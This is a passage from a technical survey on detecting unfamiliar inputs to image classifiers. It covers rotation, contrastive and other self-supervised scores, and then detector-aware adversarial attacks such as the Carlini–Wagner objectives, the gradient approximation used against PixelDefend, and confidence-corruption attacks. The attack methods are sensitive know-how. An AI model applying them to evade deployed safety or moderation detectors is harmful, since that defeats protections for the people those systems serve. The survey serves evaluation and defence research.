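The members of an ensemble can all miss the same unfamiliar input because they learn from the same labels. Self-supervised training gives a network a second task that needs no hand-made labels, such as recognising which photographs are upside down. The extra task may make the network learn features that classification doesn't need, and these may help reveal unfamiliar inputs.

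### Features that classification discards

*Using Self-Supervised Learning Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a zebra. Its stripes may be enough to identify it, but they don't show which way up it is. To tell that a zebra is upside down, a network has to learn the animal's shape. Striped fabric doesn't have that shape, but ImageNet classifiers still label it with confidence.

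Chen, Zhu and Dai (2021), in *Understanding the Role of Self-Supervised Learning in Out-of-Distribution Detection Task*, explain why an ordinary classifier loses feature information that it doesn't use to score classes. Each of the K classes has a weight vector, and its logit depends only on how far the input's features extend in that direction. Training therefore adjusts the features only along these K vectors, while weight decay (a standard penalty on large weights) removes whatever lies in other directions. For networks whose last feature layer is linear, they prove that every input's features end up in the space spanned by the K vectors. In a CIFAR-10 network with 128 features, they measured that the features spanned only nine dimensions.

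A rotation task has its own weight vectors, so the network keeps more directions. In the same experiment, the number of dimensions rose to 12, with nine for the ten classes and three for the four rotations. The limit is only approximate in ordinary networks, but it becomes more exact as they get wider.

### Rotation prediction step by step

A rotation detector works as follows:

1. During training, the developer turns each familiar image by 0°, 90°, 180° and 270° and trains the network to identify the turn.
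2. When a new image x arrives, the detector makes the same four copies and runs the network on each.
3. For each copy, it records the softmax output p_r for the rotation r that it actually applied.
4. It averages the four losses, and a high average is a sign of unfamiliarity:

score(x) = −(log p₀ + log p₉₀ + log p₁₈₀ + log p₂₇₀) / 4

The detector needs no label for the new image because it rotates the image itself. If the network gives the correct rotation probabilities of 0.99, 0.97, 0.98 and 0.96 for the four rotated copies of a familiar photograph, the score is 0.03. Probabilities of 0.7, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.5 give a score of 0.89, and a probability of 0.25 for every rotation gives 1.39.

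### Learning from a single class

This approach also works when all the training images belong to one class, such as dogs, and there are no classes for an ordinary classifier to separate. Golan and El-Yaniv (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection Using Geometric Transformations*, trained networks to distinguish 72 combinations of flips, shifts and rotations. Their simpler score is the average probability that the network gives to the correct transformation. The full score also allows for the network's usual mistakes:

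n(x) = sum over i of (α_i − 1) · log y(T_i(x))

Here T_i is a transformation, y is the list of 72 softmax outputs, and α_i is a list of numbers fitted to the outputs for training images under T_i. A higher score means a more familiar image. If the network often confuses two transformations on training images, the same confusion on a new image lowers its score only a little. The full score was only slightly better than the simple one.

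The table gives AUROCs averaged over experiments that each treat one class as familiar and the rest of the collection as unfamiliar.

| Collection | Best earlier method | 72 transformations |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 64.8% | 86.0% |
| CIFAR-100, 20 broad groups | 63.1% | 78.7% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 92.8% | 93.5% |
| Cats and dogs | 52.5% | 88.8% |

AUROC differed widely between classes, which the averages don't show. On CIFAR-10, it was 95.7% for automobiles and 72.4% for cats. It was only 58.0% for CIFAR-100's non-insect invertebrates, and Golan and El-Yaniv suspect this is because such groups are too varied.

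Hendrycks and colleagues improved the method by giving the network separate outputs for rotation, vertical shift and horizontal shift. The new method's average AUROC on CIFAR-10 was 90.1%, against 82.3% for the 72-transformation method in their comparison. A network trained with outlier exposure reached 87.3%, even though it had seen examples of unfamiliar images in training. Combining outlier exposure with the transformation task raised the average to 95.6%.

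On 30 ImageNet classes, each learned separately, outlier exposure reached 56.1%, rotation prediction 65.3% and the best self-supervised version 85.7%. Much of the improvement from 65.3% to 85.7% came from adding self-attention, a change to the network's design that lets it compare distant parts of an image. Self-attention alone raised rotation prediction to 81.6%.

### Adding rotation to an ordinary classifier

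When class labels are available, one network can learn both to classify images and to predict their rotation. Hendrycks and colleagues trained such a network on CIFAR-10 and combined its rotation score with a measure of how far its class probabilities were from equal. Across eight unfamiliar datasets, the combined score's average AUROC was 4.8 points higher than that of maximum softmax probability (MSP) on a normally trained network. The false alarm rates below are for a threshold that catches 95% of unfamiliar images.

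| Unfamiliar images | AUROC, MSP | AUROC, with rotation | False alarms, MSP | False alarms, with rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textures | 87.9% | 97.4% | 45.4% | 8.9% |
| SVHN house numbers | 91.9% | 98.9% | 25.7% | 2.7% |
| Places365 scenes | 87.7% | 92.2% | 46.0% | 38.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 87.2% | 90.9% | 45.9% | 44.9% |
| Average of all eight sets | 91.4% | 96.2% | 28.7% | 16.0% |

The largest improvements were on textures and house numbers. On CIFAR-100, the nearest set in the table, the false alarm rate fell by only one point. This experiment therefore gives little support to the paper's suggestion that self-supervision is especially helpful for near inputs.

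It is also unclear how much the rotation score contributes after training. Chen and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks in four ways and scored all of them with plain MSP, ignoring any rotation output. They averaged the results over the same eight kinds of unfamiliar images.

| Training | AUROC of MSP |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 90.7% |
| With a task of recognising one-pixel shifts | 91.8% |
| With rotated images but no rotation task | 94.9% |
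| With the rotation task | 96.5% |

The last network did about as well as the combined score of Hendrycks and colleagues, so most of the benefit may come from training with rotations rather than from testing each new image with them. In the third network, the rotated images affected only the running averages that batch normalisation uses to rescale features, but this still produced about 70% of the improvement.

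Chen and colleagues attribute this to rotated images also reducing the number of dimensions each familiar class takes up, which leaves more room for unfamiliar inputs to fall outside it. Recognising shifts, which adds dimensions to the feature space without shrinking the familiar classes, gained only 1.1 points. Preserving discarded features therefore seems to explain only a small part of the improvement in these tests.

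However, the rotation output carries information of its own. Golan and El-Yaniv trained a CIFAR-10 network on both tasks and used only its transformation output for detection. This gave an AUROC of 95.7% on small ImageNet pictures, compared with 92.1% for ODIN.

### Comparing images with their altered copies

Contrastive training replaces the guessing task with comparisons. The developer makes two altered copies of each image, for example by cropping it and changing its colours. The network learns to give copies of the same image similar feature vectors and copies of different images dissimilar ones.

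Tack, Mo and colleagues (2020), in *CSI*, also make more drastic changes, such as rotations, and train the network to treat the results as different images. As Salehi and colleagues explain, a second part of the loss trains it to identify which change was made. If z(x) is the feature vector, the basic score compares x with the training images x_m:

s(x) = (largest cos(z(x), z(x_m)) over all m) × ‖z(x)‖

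The score multiplies an image's similarity to its nearest training image by the length of its vector. An image with a similarity of 0.9 and a length of 10 scores 9, while one with a similarity of 0.8 and a length of 6 scores 4.8 and looks less familiar. The length helps because familiar images tend to have longer vectors. Salehi and colleagues attribute this to the contrastive loss, but the loss uses cosine similarity, which ignores length, so it doesn't directly reward longer vectors.

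Tack and colleagues report that CSI detects unfamiliar inputs better than earlier methods, whether the training data have one class, several unlabelled classes or several labelled ones. The results in *OpenOOD v1.5* are less favourable. On CIFAR-10, CSI's AUROC was 89.5% for near sets and 92.0% for far ones, only one or two points above MSP. Its classification accuracy was 91.2%, against about 95% for ordinary training. On CIFAR-100, its AUROC for far sets was 66.3% and its accuracy was 61.6%.

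Guille-Escuret, Rodriguez and colleagues (2022), in *CADet*, designed a score for adversarial examples as well as new classes. It makes 50 randomly cropped and flipped copies of the new image and computes two averages. The first, m_in, is the similarity among the copies themselves. The second, m_out, is their similarity to copies of 300 held-out familiar images. The score is

m_in + γ m_out

where γ gives the two parts equal variance on other familiar images. Both parts should be lower for unfamiliar inputs.

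The comparison with other images, m_out, was more useful for detecting new classes. It averaged 0.321 for ImageNet and 0.275 for ImageNet-O, a gap of about 1.1 standard deviations. The averages for m_in were 0.972 and 0.969, a gap of about a third of a standard deviation. On iNaturalist, the two scores had similar gaps, at 0.5 standard deviations for m_in and 0.6 for m_out.

| Method | iNaturalist | ImageNet-O |
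|---|---|---|
| MSP | 88.6% | 56.1% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 89.5% | 80.2% |
| CADet, contrastive network | 83.4% | 82.3% |
| CADet's score, ordinary classifier | 95.3% | 70.7% |

By these AUROCs, the contrastive network does better only on ImageNet-O, where the choice of images puts classifier-based scores at a disadvantage. On iNaturalist, the same formula worked much better with a network trained on class labels than with the contrastive network.

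### Making outliers from familiar features

BootOOD, the method of Wang and colleagues, creates its own artificial outliers. It first trains a classifier until the features of each class gather tightly around their average, with all the class averages about equally far from a common centre. It then mixes the features of two images from different classes:

h = λh_i + (1 − λ)h_j

If the class averages lie at distance m from the centre, a mixture of two of them lies closer:

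distance² = m² (1 − 2λ(1 − λ)K/(K − 1))

With ten classes, an equal mixture of two classes is two-thirds as far from the centre as the class averages. An extra output trains the network to keep such mixtures close to the centre, on the assumption that unfamiliar inputs resembling the training data also fall between classes. After training, the detector discards this output and applies an ordinary score, such as MSP or feature length, in a single pass. The method is self-supervised only in how it makes its outliers, and it still needs class labels.

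The table gives AUROCs on the OpenOOD sets. The rotation figures come from *OpenOOD v1.5* and the others from Wang and colleagues.

| Method | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | ImageNet-200, near | ImageNet-200, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 87.7% | 91.0% | 83.3% | 90.1% |
| Rotation prediction | 92.7% | – | 81.6% | 92.6% |
| BootOOD | 92.4% | 96.3% | 84.2% | 89.3% |

Wang and colleagues claim that BootOOD is better at near detection than every other method trained without real outliers. They report only 86.6% for rotation prediction on CIFAR-10, but from a network with a classification accuracy of 80.2%. The network in *OpenOOD v1.5* had an accuracy of 95.4%, and its rotation score is slightly higher than BootOOD's. On ImageNet-200, BootOOD beats MSP by less than a point on near sets and trails it by almost a point on far ones.

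BootOOD also uses a different final score on each dataset. Wang and colleagues write that they chose each score using only familiar validation images, which cannot show how well a score detects unfamiliar ones. On every dataset, the chosen score also had the highest AUROC in their results.

### Weaknesses on ordinary inputs

Transformation tasks work badly on objects that look the same after the transformation. Golan and El-Yaniv trained a network on images of the digit 8 to tell them from their mirror images. A mirrored 8 still looks like an 8, and the AUROC for detecting 3s was only 64.6%. When they trained on 3s and tested on 8s, it was 95.7%. Training on 8s to recognise a seven-pixel shift instead of a flip raised the AUROC for detecting 3s to 91.9%. A developer can anticipate this problem without unfamiliar data by checking whether the network can do the task on familiar images.

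Unfamiliar objects can also have an obvious orientation. A network that has learned which way up cars go can probably tell which way up buses go, so its rotation score may not flag buses as unfamiliar. Golan and El-Yaniv argue that detection gets worse as the task gets easier on unfamiliar images, but they did not vary that difficulty separately. In *OpenOOD v1.5*, rotation prediction reached 76.4% on CIFAR-100's near sets, about five points below MSP with temperature scaling. This weak result is consistent with Golan and El-Yaniv's argument but does not prove it.

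The method can also reject familiar objects, even if the network recognises rotations perfectly. If the camera is on its side, the network will give the wrong answer for all four rotated copies of the image, and the detector will reject the object.

The choice of transformation clearly matters, as the difference between one-pixel shifts and rotations showed, but the reasons are less certain. Golan and El-Yaniv found that blurring, sharpening and changing brightness curves made detection worse, and they suppose that these changes erase important features. Guille-Escuret and colleagues conjecture that CADet does poorly on iNaturalist because contrastive training relies heavily on backgrounds, and iNaturalist's backgrounds resemble ImageNet's. They did not test this by changing the backgrounds.

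Rotation prediction takes 4 passes per image, the full set of transformations takes 72, and CADet takes 50. Guille-Escuret and colleagues found that CADet may need fewer copies without losing much accuracy, but contrastive training also takes a lot of computation and ran for 800 rounds on eight graphics processors. For a classifier with labelled data, the results of Chen and colleagues suggest training with rotations and then scoring each new image once with MSP, which takes less computation.

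## How does an attacker evade a detector that reads a classifier's outputs?

Maximum softmax probability (MSP), energy and the other output scores are computed from a classifier's logits. An attacker who can use the classifier's gradients to change the label can therefore also use them to change the score. If the attacker knows the detector, they can search for an input that is misclassified and still gets a score the detector accepts.

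### Why static attacks flatter a detector

A static attack is designed only to produce a wrong label, so it may leave traces that a detector can find. One common trace is low confidence. An attack that minimizes the change to the input stops as soon as the wrong class's logit exceeds the right one's. The two leading logits are then almost equal, so MSP is at most about 50%, and a confidence threshold may well catch the input. If the attacker continues until the wrong class's logit leads by 5, and the other classes have negligible probability, MSP rises above 99%.

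Other traces of an attack appear only because of peculiarities in the dataset. One detector that Carlini and Wagner studied uses principal components, the directions in which a collection of images varies, sorted from most to least variable. Adversarial MNIST digits had unusually large values in the least variable directions because the attack had slightly brightened the border pixels, which are almost always black in real digits. An attacker who knows this can avoid changing the border. On CIFAR-10 photographs, which have no such border, the detector found no difference between real and adversarial images.

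Testing against a weak attack overstates a detector's performance even more. A network trained to recognise adversarial examples from the classifier's inner layers caught 99% of those made with two simple methods. The best version that Carlini and Wagner could train caught 81% of those made with a stronger static attack, with a false alarm rate of 28%.

### The detector-aware objective

A detector-aware attacker looks for an altered input x′ that minimises

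ℓ_class(x′) + λ ℓ_det(x′), subject to D(x, x′) ≤ ε

The classification term ℓ_class is low when the classifier gives the label the attacker wants, and the detector term ℓ_det is low when the detector accepts x′. The weight λ sets how much the detector term counts, and setting λ = 0 gives a static attack.

The terms an attacker needs depend on the goal. Getting a misclassified input accepted requires both the misclassification term and the detector term. For an unfamiliar input, the detector term may be enough, because there is no correct label to avoid. An attacker can also corrupt the classifier's confidence without changing any labels, in which case keeping the label is a constraint on x′.

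Carlini and Wagner use a version that looks for the smallest successful change instead of setting a budget:

minimise ‖x′ − x‖² + c (ℓ_class(x′) + ℓ_det(x′))

where ℓ_class(x′) = max(largest other logit − z_t, −κ)

Here z_t is the logit of the class t that the attacker wants, and κ is the lead at which the term stops rewarding further confidence. The attacker finds a suitable c by trying a range of values. If c is too small, the label doesn't change, and if it is too large, the image changes more than necessary.

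The search works badly if a term varies by several orders of magnitude, because no single c then suits the whole path from the original image to the altered one. Softmax outputs vary in this way, so the attack uses logits. For a detector with its own output z_D, which is positive when it suspects an attack, Carlini and Wagner add an artificial class with the logit

(z_D + 1) × largest ordinary logit

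If the largest ordinary logit is 8, the artificial class has a logit of 12 when z_D is 0.5, so that class wins, and a logit of 4 when z_D is −0.5, so it loses. An ordinary attack that makes class t win therefore fools both the classifier and the detector.

### Ten detectors and three levels of knowledge

Carlini and Wagner tested ten detectors from seven papers on MNIST and CIFAR-10. They ran a static attack, an attack with full knowledge of the detector, and an attack by someone who knew only how its designers trained it. The table covers the first two. Distances are average L2 distances between the original and altered images. Without a detector, the attack needs a distance of 2.05 on MNIST.

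| Detector | Static attack | Attack with full knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Extra class for adversarial examples | Caught 98.5% on MNIST | Always succeeded, distance 2.26 |
| Separate network that reads the image | Caught 98% on MNIST | Always succeeded, distance 2.31 |
| Separate network that reads inner layers | Caught 81% on CIFAR-10, 28% false alarms | Succeeded with a 34% larger distance |
| Principal components of the image | Worked on MNIST only | Succeeded by changing only the main components |
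| Classifier that uses only the main components | – | Easier than attacking an ordinary convolutional network |
| Principal components of inner layers | First stage caught 62% on MNIST, 37% false alarms | Not needed |
| Statistical comparison of two sets of images | Found no difference, even with 10,000 CIFAR-10 images | Not needed |
| Kernel density of internal features | Worked on MNIST only | Succeeded on MNIST, distance 3.81 |
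| Disagreement under dropout | Caught 75% on MNIST, 95% on CIFAR-10 | 98% success, distance 3.68 on MNIST |
| Blurring the image before classifying it | Undid 80% of low-confidence attacks on MNIST | Succeeded with no larger distance |

Six of the ten detectors were much less effective than their designers believed even against the static attack, and none withstood an attacker with full knowledge. The detectors that relied on a second neural network were among the easiest to evade. Carlini and Wagner find this unsurprising because an attack that can fool one network can usually fool two.

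Kernel density raised the attacker's cost most on MNIST. The detector compares the classifier's last hidden features G(x) with those of the training images s in the predicted class:

KDE(x) = average over s of exp(−‖G(x) − G(s)‖² / σ²)

A low value means that few training images have similar features. To evade it, the attacker first fools the classifier, then starts from the resulting image and adds the detector term

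ℓ_det(x′) = max(−log KDE(x′) − m, 0)

where m is the median of −log KDE over the training images. The term reaches zero when x′ has a higher density than half of the training images. The average distance rose from 2.05 to 3.81, at which point people may start to notice the changes. On CIFAR-10 the detector gave no protection at all, because even the static attack produced an image with a *higher* density than the original 80% of the time.

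The dropout detector made evasion hardest on CIFAR-10. It runs the classifier 30 times with dropout on and rejects the input if the softmax outputs vary too much. When Carlini and Wagner first attacked it with their artificial-class method, it still caught 60% of the altered images. The variance was computed from softmax outputs, which gave the search poor gradients, so the 60% was not evidence of partial robustness.

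They then replaced the detector term. They fixed many random dropout patterns, which gave them many slightly different networks, and searched for an image that all of these networks assigned to the wrong class. When all the networks agree on the wrong label, the variance is small without the attacker having to target it. This attack succeeded 98% of the time. On CIFAR-10 it needed about five times the usual distance, but the changes were still invisible. (The paper calls the MNIST distance of 3.68 the largest for any detector, but its own figure for kernel density is higher.)

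Hiding the detector's parameters helped little. For the extra-class detector, Carlini and Wagner trained a substitute on a separate half of the data and attacked the substitute. The altered images fooled the real system 98% of the time, at an average distance of 5.3 from the originals, compared with 5.1 for the same kind of attack on an unprotected classifier. An attacker with only 5% of the training data evaded the kernel density detector with no increase in distance. Images made against one dropout network fooled another 90% of the time, or 98% when the distance was 15% larger.

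Carlini and Wagner draw several rules for evaluation from these results:

- Test with a strong iterative attack, because most detectors that catch weak attacks fail against stronger ones.
- Show that an attacker with full knowledge fails, using a smooth objective that is lowest when the classifier errs and the detector accepts.
- Report the detection rate and the false alarm rate together, including the detection rate at 1% false alarms.
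- Use more than MNIST, since detectors that worked there often did nothing on CIFAR-10.
- Publish the code. The designers of seven of the ten detectors had not, even when asked.

The experiments date from 2017 and used small images, but attacks on larger classifiers and newer scores have given similar results.

### Making unfamiliar inputs look familiar

An attacker who starts from an unfamiliar input can choose any picture. In *Better the Devil you Know*, Sehwag, Bhagoji and colleagues (2019) altered unfamiliar images so that classifiers would assign them to a chosen class with high confidence. In their CIFAR-10 example, average confidence was 99% on ordinary test images, 53% on unaltered unfamiliar images and 100% on unfamiliar images altered so that the classifier would classify them as "cat".

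An attacker needs only one term in the objective to fool both the classifier and a detector that relies on softmax confidence. Raising the softmax output of "cat" produces the label the attacker wants and also makes the input look familiar. Sehwag and colleagues tested ODIN and a classifier trained to give equal probabilities to all classes on artificial outliers. These detectors could catch close to 85% of unaltered unfamiliar images, but they missed up to 99.8% of the altered ones in the worst combination of network and dataset.

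Defences that train on adversarial examples mainly protect images close to familiar ones, so they are also weaker against attacks that start from unfamiliar images. Against classifiers trained this way, these attacks reached the attacker's chosen class up to four times as often as attacks that started from familiar images. Sehwag and colleagues also report that they successfully attacked a commercial content-moderation service using only the probabilities it returned.

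Larger networks with more pretraining still had the weakness. Fort (2022), in *Adversarial vulnerability of powerful near out-of-distribution detection*, attacked detectors built on a large vision transformer, with CIFAR-100 as the familiar data and CIFAR-10 as the unfamiliar data. The attack follows the gradient of the detector's score, and its objective needs no classification term. It could change each pixel value by at most 1/255, one step on the usual scale of 256 brightness levels.

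| Score | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 94.3% | 27.5% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 98.0% | 41.3% |
| Relative Mahalanobis distance | 97.1% | 71.8% |
| CLIP with class names | 94.7% | Below 10% |

On three of the four scores, the altered unfamiliar images usually ranked as more familiar than real familiar ones. The relative Mahalanobis distance, which subtracts the input's distance to a single Gaussian fitted to all the familiar data, resisted the attack best. But Fort used one attack with an arbitrarily chosen step size on 128 images, so a better-tuned attack might narrow its advantage.

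The CLIP detector had the names of both the familiar and unfamiliar classes. Its score was the image's highest similarity to a familiar name minus its highest similarity to an unfamiliar one. The extra names improve detection on ordinary images but give no protection against this attack, because a gradient step can raise the first similarity while lowering the second.

The attack was no less effective on unfamiliar inputs far from the training data than on near ones. When the unfamiliar data were house numbers from SVHN, it lowered the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance from 99.4% to 34.5%. The attack can also make familiar inputs look unfamiliar. An invisible change to a familiar picture of a crab moved its Mahalanobis score from the middle of the familiar range to the level of clearly unfamiliar images, which would cause a false alarm.

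The attack's success depends partly on which pixels the attacker can change. The transformer takes images of 384 × 384 pixels, so the system first enlarges the 32 × 32 originals. Fort altered the enlarged versions, which have 144 times as many pixels. When the attack could change only the original pixels, the Mahalanobis distance kept an AUROC of 93.1% and the relative version 90.1%. A system that receives small images and enlarges them itself is therefore harder to attack at this budget than the main results suggest. Ordinary photographs lack this protection because they already have plenty of pixels.

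### Corrupting confidence without changing any label

*Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy* (Galil and El-Yaniv, 2021) describes an attack on the confidence scores that a system uses to decide which inputs to answer. For each image, the method computes the gradient of the classifier's confidence in its predicted label. It then alters the image in one step that lowers the confidence if the label is right and raises it if the label is wrong. If the step changes the label, the method halves the step and tries again. Accuracy stays exactly the same, so an operator who monitors only accuracy won't notice the attack.

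To measure the damage, suppose the system answers only the 10% of images it is most confident about, then 20%, and so on up to 100%, and we record the error rate among its answers each time. The average error rate over all shares of images answered is low when the errors are concentrated among the least confident answers. The table shows this average for ImageNet classifiers when the attacker has full access to the network. The step size is on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1.

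| Largest step | ResNet-50 | EfficientNet-B0 |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 7.0% | 6.9% |
| 0.00005 | 8.6% | 8.1% |
| 0.0005 | 26.9% | 29.2% |
| 0.005 | 55.5% | 55.3% |

The last row is close to the worst possible result. If a share e of all predictions is wrong and every wrong prediction outranks every right one, the average is

e (1 + log(1/e))

EfficientNet-B0 misclassifies 22.3% of the images, so its worst possible average is 55.8%. An average of 55.3% is possible only if nearly all the errors rank among the most confident predictions. A user who accepted only the most confident 20% of answers would therefore get almost nothing but errors, yet the paper's introduction puts the errors among the most confident predictions at only about 20%.

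The attack works with much less than full access to the target network. Galil and El-Yaniv also ran it with gradients computed on ten other ResNet-50 networks, using the target only to check which labels it predicted. With the largest step set to 0.005, the average rose from 7.0% to 43.7% for a ResNet-50 and from 6.9% to 18.5% for EfficientNet-B0.

Other ways of measuring confidence failed too. On MobileNetV2 with the same kind of indirect attack, the average rose from 9.0% to 23.7% for softmax confidence and from 9.5% to 21.3% for a dropout score based on 30 runs. SelectiveNet, which has a separate output trained to decide when to abstain, normally misclassified 0.67% of the CIFAR-10 images it accepted. The attack raised this to 7.7% when it targeted the abstaining output, the obvious choice, and to 8.3% when it targeted the softmax output. Carlini and Wagner's experiments with dropout also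 showed that the obvious target was not the most effective.

The smallest changes to an image might not survive in practice, because rounding the pixels to ordinary 8-bit values would remove a step of 0.0005, which is about an eighth of one brightness level. The attacker may also need to know which predictions are wrong. Galil and El-Yaniv suggest using another accurate model to find out, but they point out that some attackers don't need this information. For example, someone who wants a lender to make bad loans could raise the classifier's confidence in every approval and lower it in every refusal.

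### How the weight on the detector changes the result

An attacker who wants a misclassified input accepted has to satisfy both terms of the objective, and the balance between them can decide how strong a detector appears. Gursoy and Mansard (2026), in *TriScore*, give unusually clear figures on this for their own detector. TriScore combines three signals from one classifier:

- the energy score, computed after subtracting each class's average logit on familiar images;
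- a measure of how easily a small change in the internal features would close the gap between the leading class and its nearest rivals;
- the change in the softmax outputs when the image is flipped or slightly cropped.

A detector can combine three signals on the idea that an attack may preserve one but will have trouble preserving all three. Each input's score gives more weight to that input's most abnormal signals.

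Against ten static attacks on ImageNet images, TriScore had the highest average AUROC of the 16 methods compared on each of four networks, at 62.1% to 72.0%. MSP reached 58.4% to 61.4% and energy 54.6% to 70.3%. These figures are modest, given that the attacks did not take the detector into account. At a 5% false alarm rate, TriScore caught only 6.4% to 13.2% of the altered images.

For the detector-aware attack, Gursoy and Mansard gave the attacker full access and let it change each pixel value by up to 4/255. They scaled the gradients of the two terms to the same length before adding them, so λ = 1 gives both terms equal influence. They ran 40 steps of projected gradient descent on 2,000 images per network. The table shows the share of images that the classifier got wrong and TriScore accepted, at a threshold that rejects 5% of familiar images. The last column, calculated from the paper's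 counts, shows how many images the classifier got wrong before any attack.

| Network | λ = 0 (detector ignored) | λ = 0.25 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 1 | λ = 2 | λ = 4 | Wrong before the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 77.0% | 96.0% | 95.3% | 70.7% | 26.2% | 24.2% | 24.4% |
| RegNet | 44.7% | 97.2% | 97.1% | 87.4% | 17.6% | 14.8% | 14.7% |
| ViT-B/16 | 33.2% | 82.4% | 86.5% | 80.6% | 24.7% | 20.2% | 20.0% |
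| Swin-T | 16.3% | 98.9% | 99.3% | 97.4% | 31.0% | 21.6% | 19.0% |

The attack succeeded on 86% to 99% of images with the best weight λ for each network, but on only 15% to 24% with λ = 4. On Swin-T, the detector stops fewer than one in a hundred attacks at λ = 0.5. A tester who tried only λ = 0 and λ = 4 on that network would have found success rates of 16.3% and 21.6%, and might have concluded that the detector stops about four attacks in five.

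At λ = 4, the success rates in the last column almost match the classifier's ordinary error rates, so the attack probably changed very few labels. It used its budget to make images look familiar, including those the classifier already got wrong. A likely reason is that an image has to cross a decision boundary before its label changes. Near the boundary, the leading class has hardly any advantage over its rivals, which is one of the signs TriScore uses to flag an input. If the detector term dominates, it keeps pushing the image back from the boundary. On ResNet-50, an attack with λ = 4 did far worse than one without the detector term.

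A detector-aware evaluation therefore needs to test a range of weights and judge the detector by the attacker's best result. Success at λ = 0 does not reliably show how weak the detector is. Swin-T looked the safest of the four networks when the attacker ignored TriScore, but it was the least safe when the attacker took TriScore into account. The λ = 0 results differ sharply from the earlier benchmark, where TriScore caught fewer than one altered image in ten on Swin-T. Even for static attacks, the detection rate for one attack may be a poor guide to the rate for a slightly different one.

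Gursoy and Mansard conclude that TriScore is not robust to detector-aware attacks and limit their claims to static ones. They suggest random or non-differentiable ways of combining the signals as possible defences, since the attacker would then not have a clean gradient to follow. These defences may not be enough, because the dropout detector was also random and its variance gave poor gradients, yet an attack with a different objective evaded it 98% of the time.

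Gursoy and Mansard also tested other detectors on the images made to evade TriScore. MSP, the maximum logit, energy and two other scores each missed at least 99% of these images at the same false alarm rate. They caution that they did not optimise an attack against each of these scores, so the result shows only that attacks on TriScore transfer to them. It doesn't show which score is most robust, but an attack designed for MSP or energy alone could raise that score's miss rate by at most one percentage point.

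## Do density models, ensembles and self-supervised scores resist attack?

MSP and energy are easy to evade because the same logits determine both the label and the score. Density models measure how probable the image is, ensembles measure whether several networks agree about it, and self-supervised scores measure how well a network does on a task unrelated to the label. An attack on the label need not affect these measurements, so they may detect a static attack. Researchers have tested density models against detector-aware attacks much more thoroughly than they have tested self-supervised scores.

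### Low density as a sign of tampering

*PixelDefend* (Song, Nowozin and colleagues, 2017) proposed that adversarial examples mostly lie in regions where the training distribution has very low probability. A classifier has few training examples there, so its answers are unreliable. If this is right, a density model should be able to flag adversarial examples without any information about the classifier or the attack.

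They trained a PixelCNN on clean CIFAR-10 photographs and attacked a separate classifier, letting each attack change every colour value by up to 8 steps on the scale from 0 to 255. The altered images had systematically lower likelihoods than clean ones, although the changes were barely visible. To turn this into a test, Song and colleagues rank a new image among the N training images. If T of them have a likelihood no higher than the new image's, its p-value is

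p = (T + 1) / (N + 1)

With 50,000 training images, an image that ranks above only 499 of them has a p-value of about 0.01. The test worked best on attacks that made larger changes and less well on those that searched for the smallest change needed to alter the label.

Random noise of the same size also lowered the likelihood but reduced the classifier's accuracy much less, so low density can't fully explain why adversarial examples cause errors. The test also flags only low likelihoods. Images of house numbers would usually pass with a p-value near 1, because a PixelCNN trained on CIFAR-10 assigns them higher likelihoods than its own training photographs.

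Song and colleagues' main proposal, PixelDefend, repairs images instead of rejecting them. It goes through an image one colour value at a time, replacing each with whichever value within a fixed distance of the original is most probable under the PixelCNN. With a distance of 16, for example, a value of 120 could become anything from 104 to 136. An unmodified classifier then labels the repaired image. Song and colleagues reported that accuracy under the strongest attack they tried rose from 32% to 70% on CIFAR-10 and from 63% to 84% on Fashion-MNIST.

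### Attacking through the repair step

The attacks in those tests had full access to the classifier but did not account for the repair step. PixelDefend makes 3,072 choices in sequence for a CIFAR-10 image, and gradients tend to vanish through such a long chain. Song and colleagues dismissed the possibility of attacking the whole system for this reason and because of the computation required.

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) describes a way around the problem. Let g be the repair step and f the classifier. The attacker runs g normally to find out which image the classifier will receive, but computes the gradient as if g had returned its input unchanged:

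gradient of f(g(x)) ≈ gradient of f, evaluated at g(x)

The approximation is reasonable because a repaired image is always close to the original. Each step is slightly wrong, so the attack may need more steps, but it still finds an adversarial example.

At a budget of 0.031, or about 8/255, the new attack reduced PixelDefend's accuracy with an ordinarily trained classifier from the claimed 46% to 9%. Training the classifier on adversarial examples helped, but adding PixelDefend to such a classifier gave no further robustness. The paper examined nine defences from a single 2018 conference, including PixelDefend. Seven of them relied on making gradients hard to use, and the attacks defeated six of those completely and the seventh partly.

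The attack on PixelDefend was designed to make the classifier mislabel the repaired image, not to pass the p-value test. It shows that moving an image towards higher density doesn't reliably restore the right label, but it doesn't show that the altered images had ordinary likelihoods.

A related defence gives more direct evidence against the low-density hypothesis. Defense-GAN replaces each image with the closest one that a trained image generator can produce. For MNIST digits, attackers found images that the generator could produce and that closely resembled real digits, but that the classifier labelled differently. A perfect search for the closest image would return these images unchanged. Defense-GAN's search is imperfect and sometimes spoils the attack, so the defence kept an accuracy of 55% under attack. The result shows that a generator trained on real images can produce images that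 fool a classifier. It doesn't prove that adversarial examples can have high density, because a generator can also produce improbable images.

### Flows under attack

A density model is easier to attack when it scores an image than when it repairs one. A normalizing flow's likelihood is differentiable, so an attacker can add it to the attack objective and follow its gradient.

Kopetzki, Charpentier and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Robustness of Predictive Uncertainty Estimation*, tested a model called PostNet, which uses normalizing flows to estimate the density of familiar data. PostNet belongs to a group of models that output a positive number α_c for each class instead of a plain list of probabilities. The probability of class c is its share of the total:

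p_c = α_c / (α₁ + … + α_K)

The total of the outputs measures how much evidence the model has. Outputs of (90, 5, 5) and (1.8, 0.1, 0.1) both give the first class a probability of 90%, but the second suggests the input is unfamiliar because its total is 2 rather than 100.

Kopetzki and colleagues first ran static attacks, which aimed only to change the label. PostNet's accuracy collapsed, and its uncertainty did not rise enough to reveal the attack, even when the changes to the input were large. In one example, models they tested labelled an altered picture of a frog a "deer" or a "bird" with at least as much evidence as before the attack. PostNet was better at detecting a weaker, single-step gradient attack and large changes to tabular data, where density estimation tends to work better than on images.

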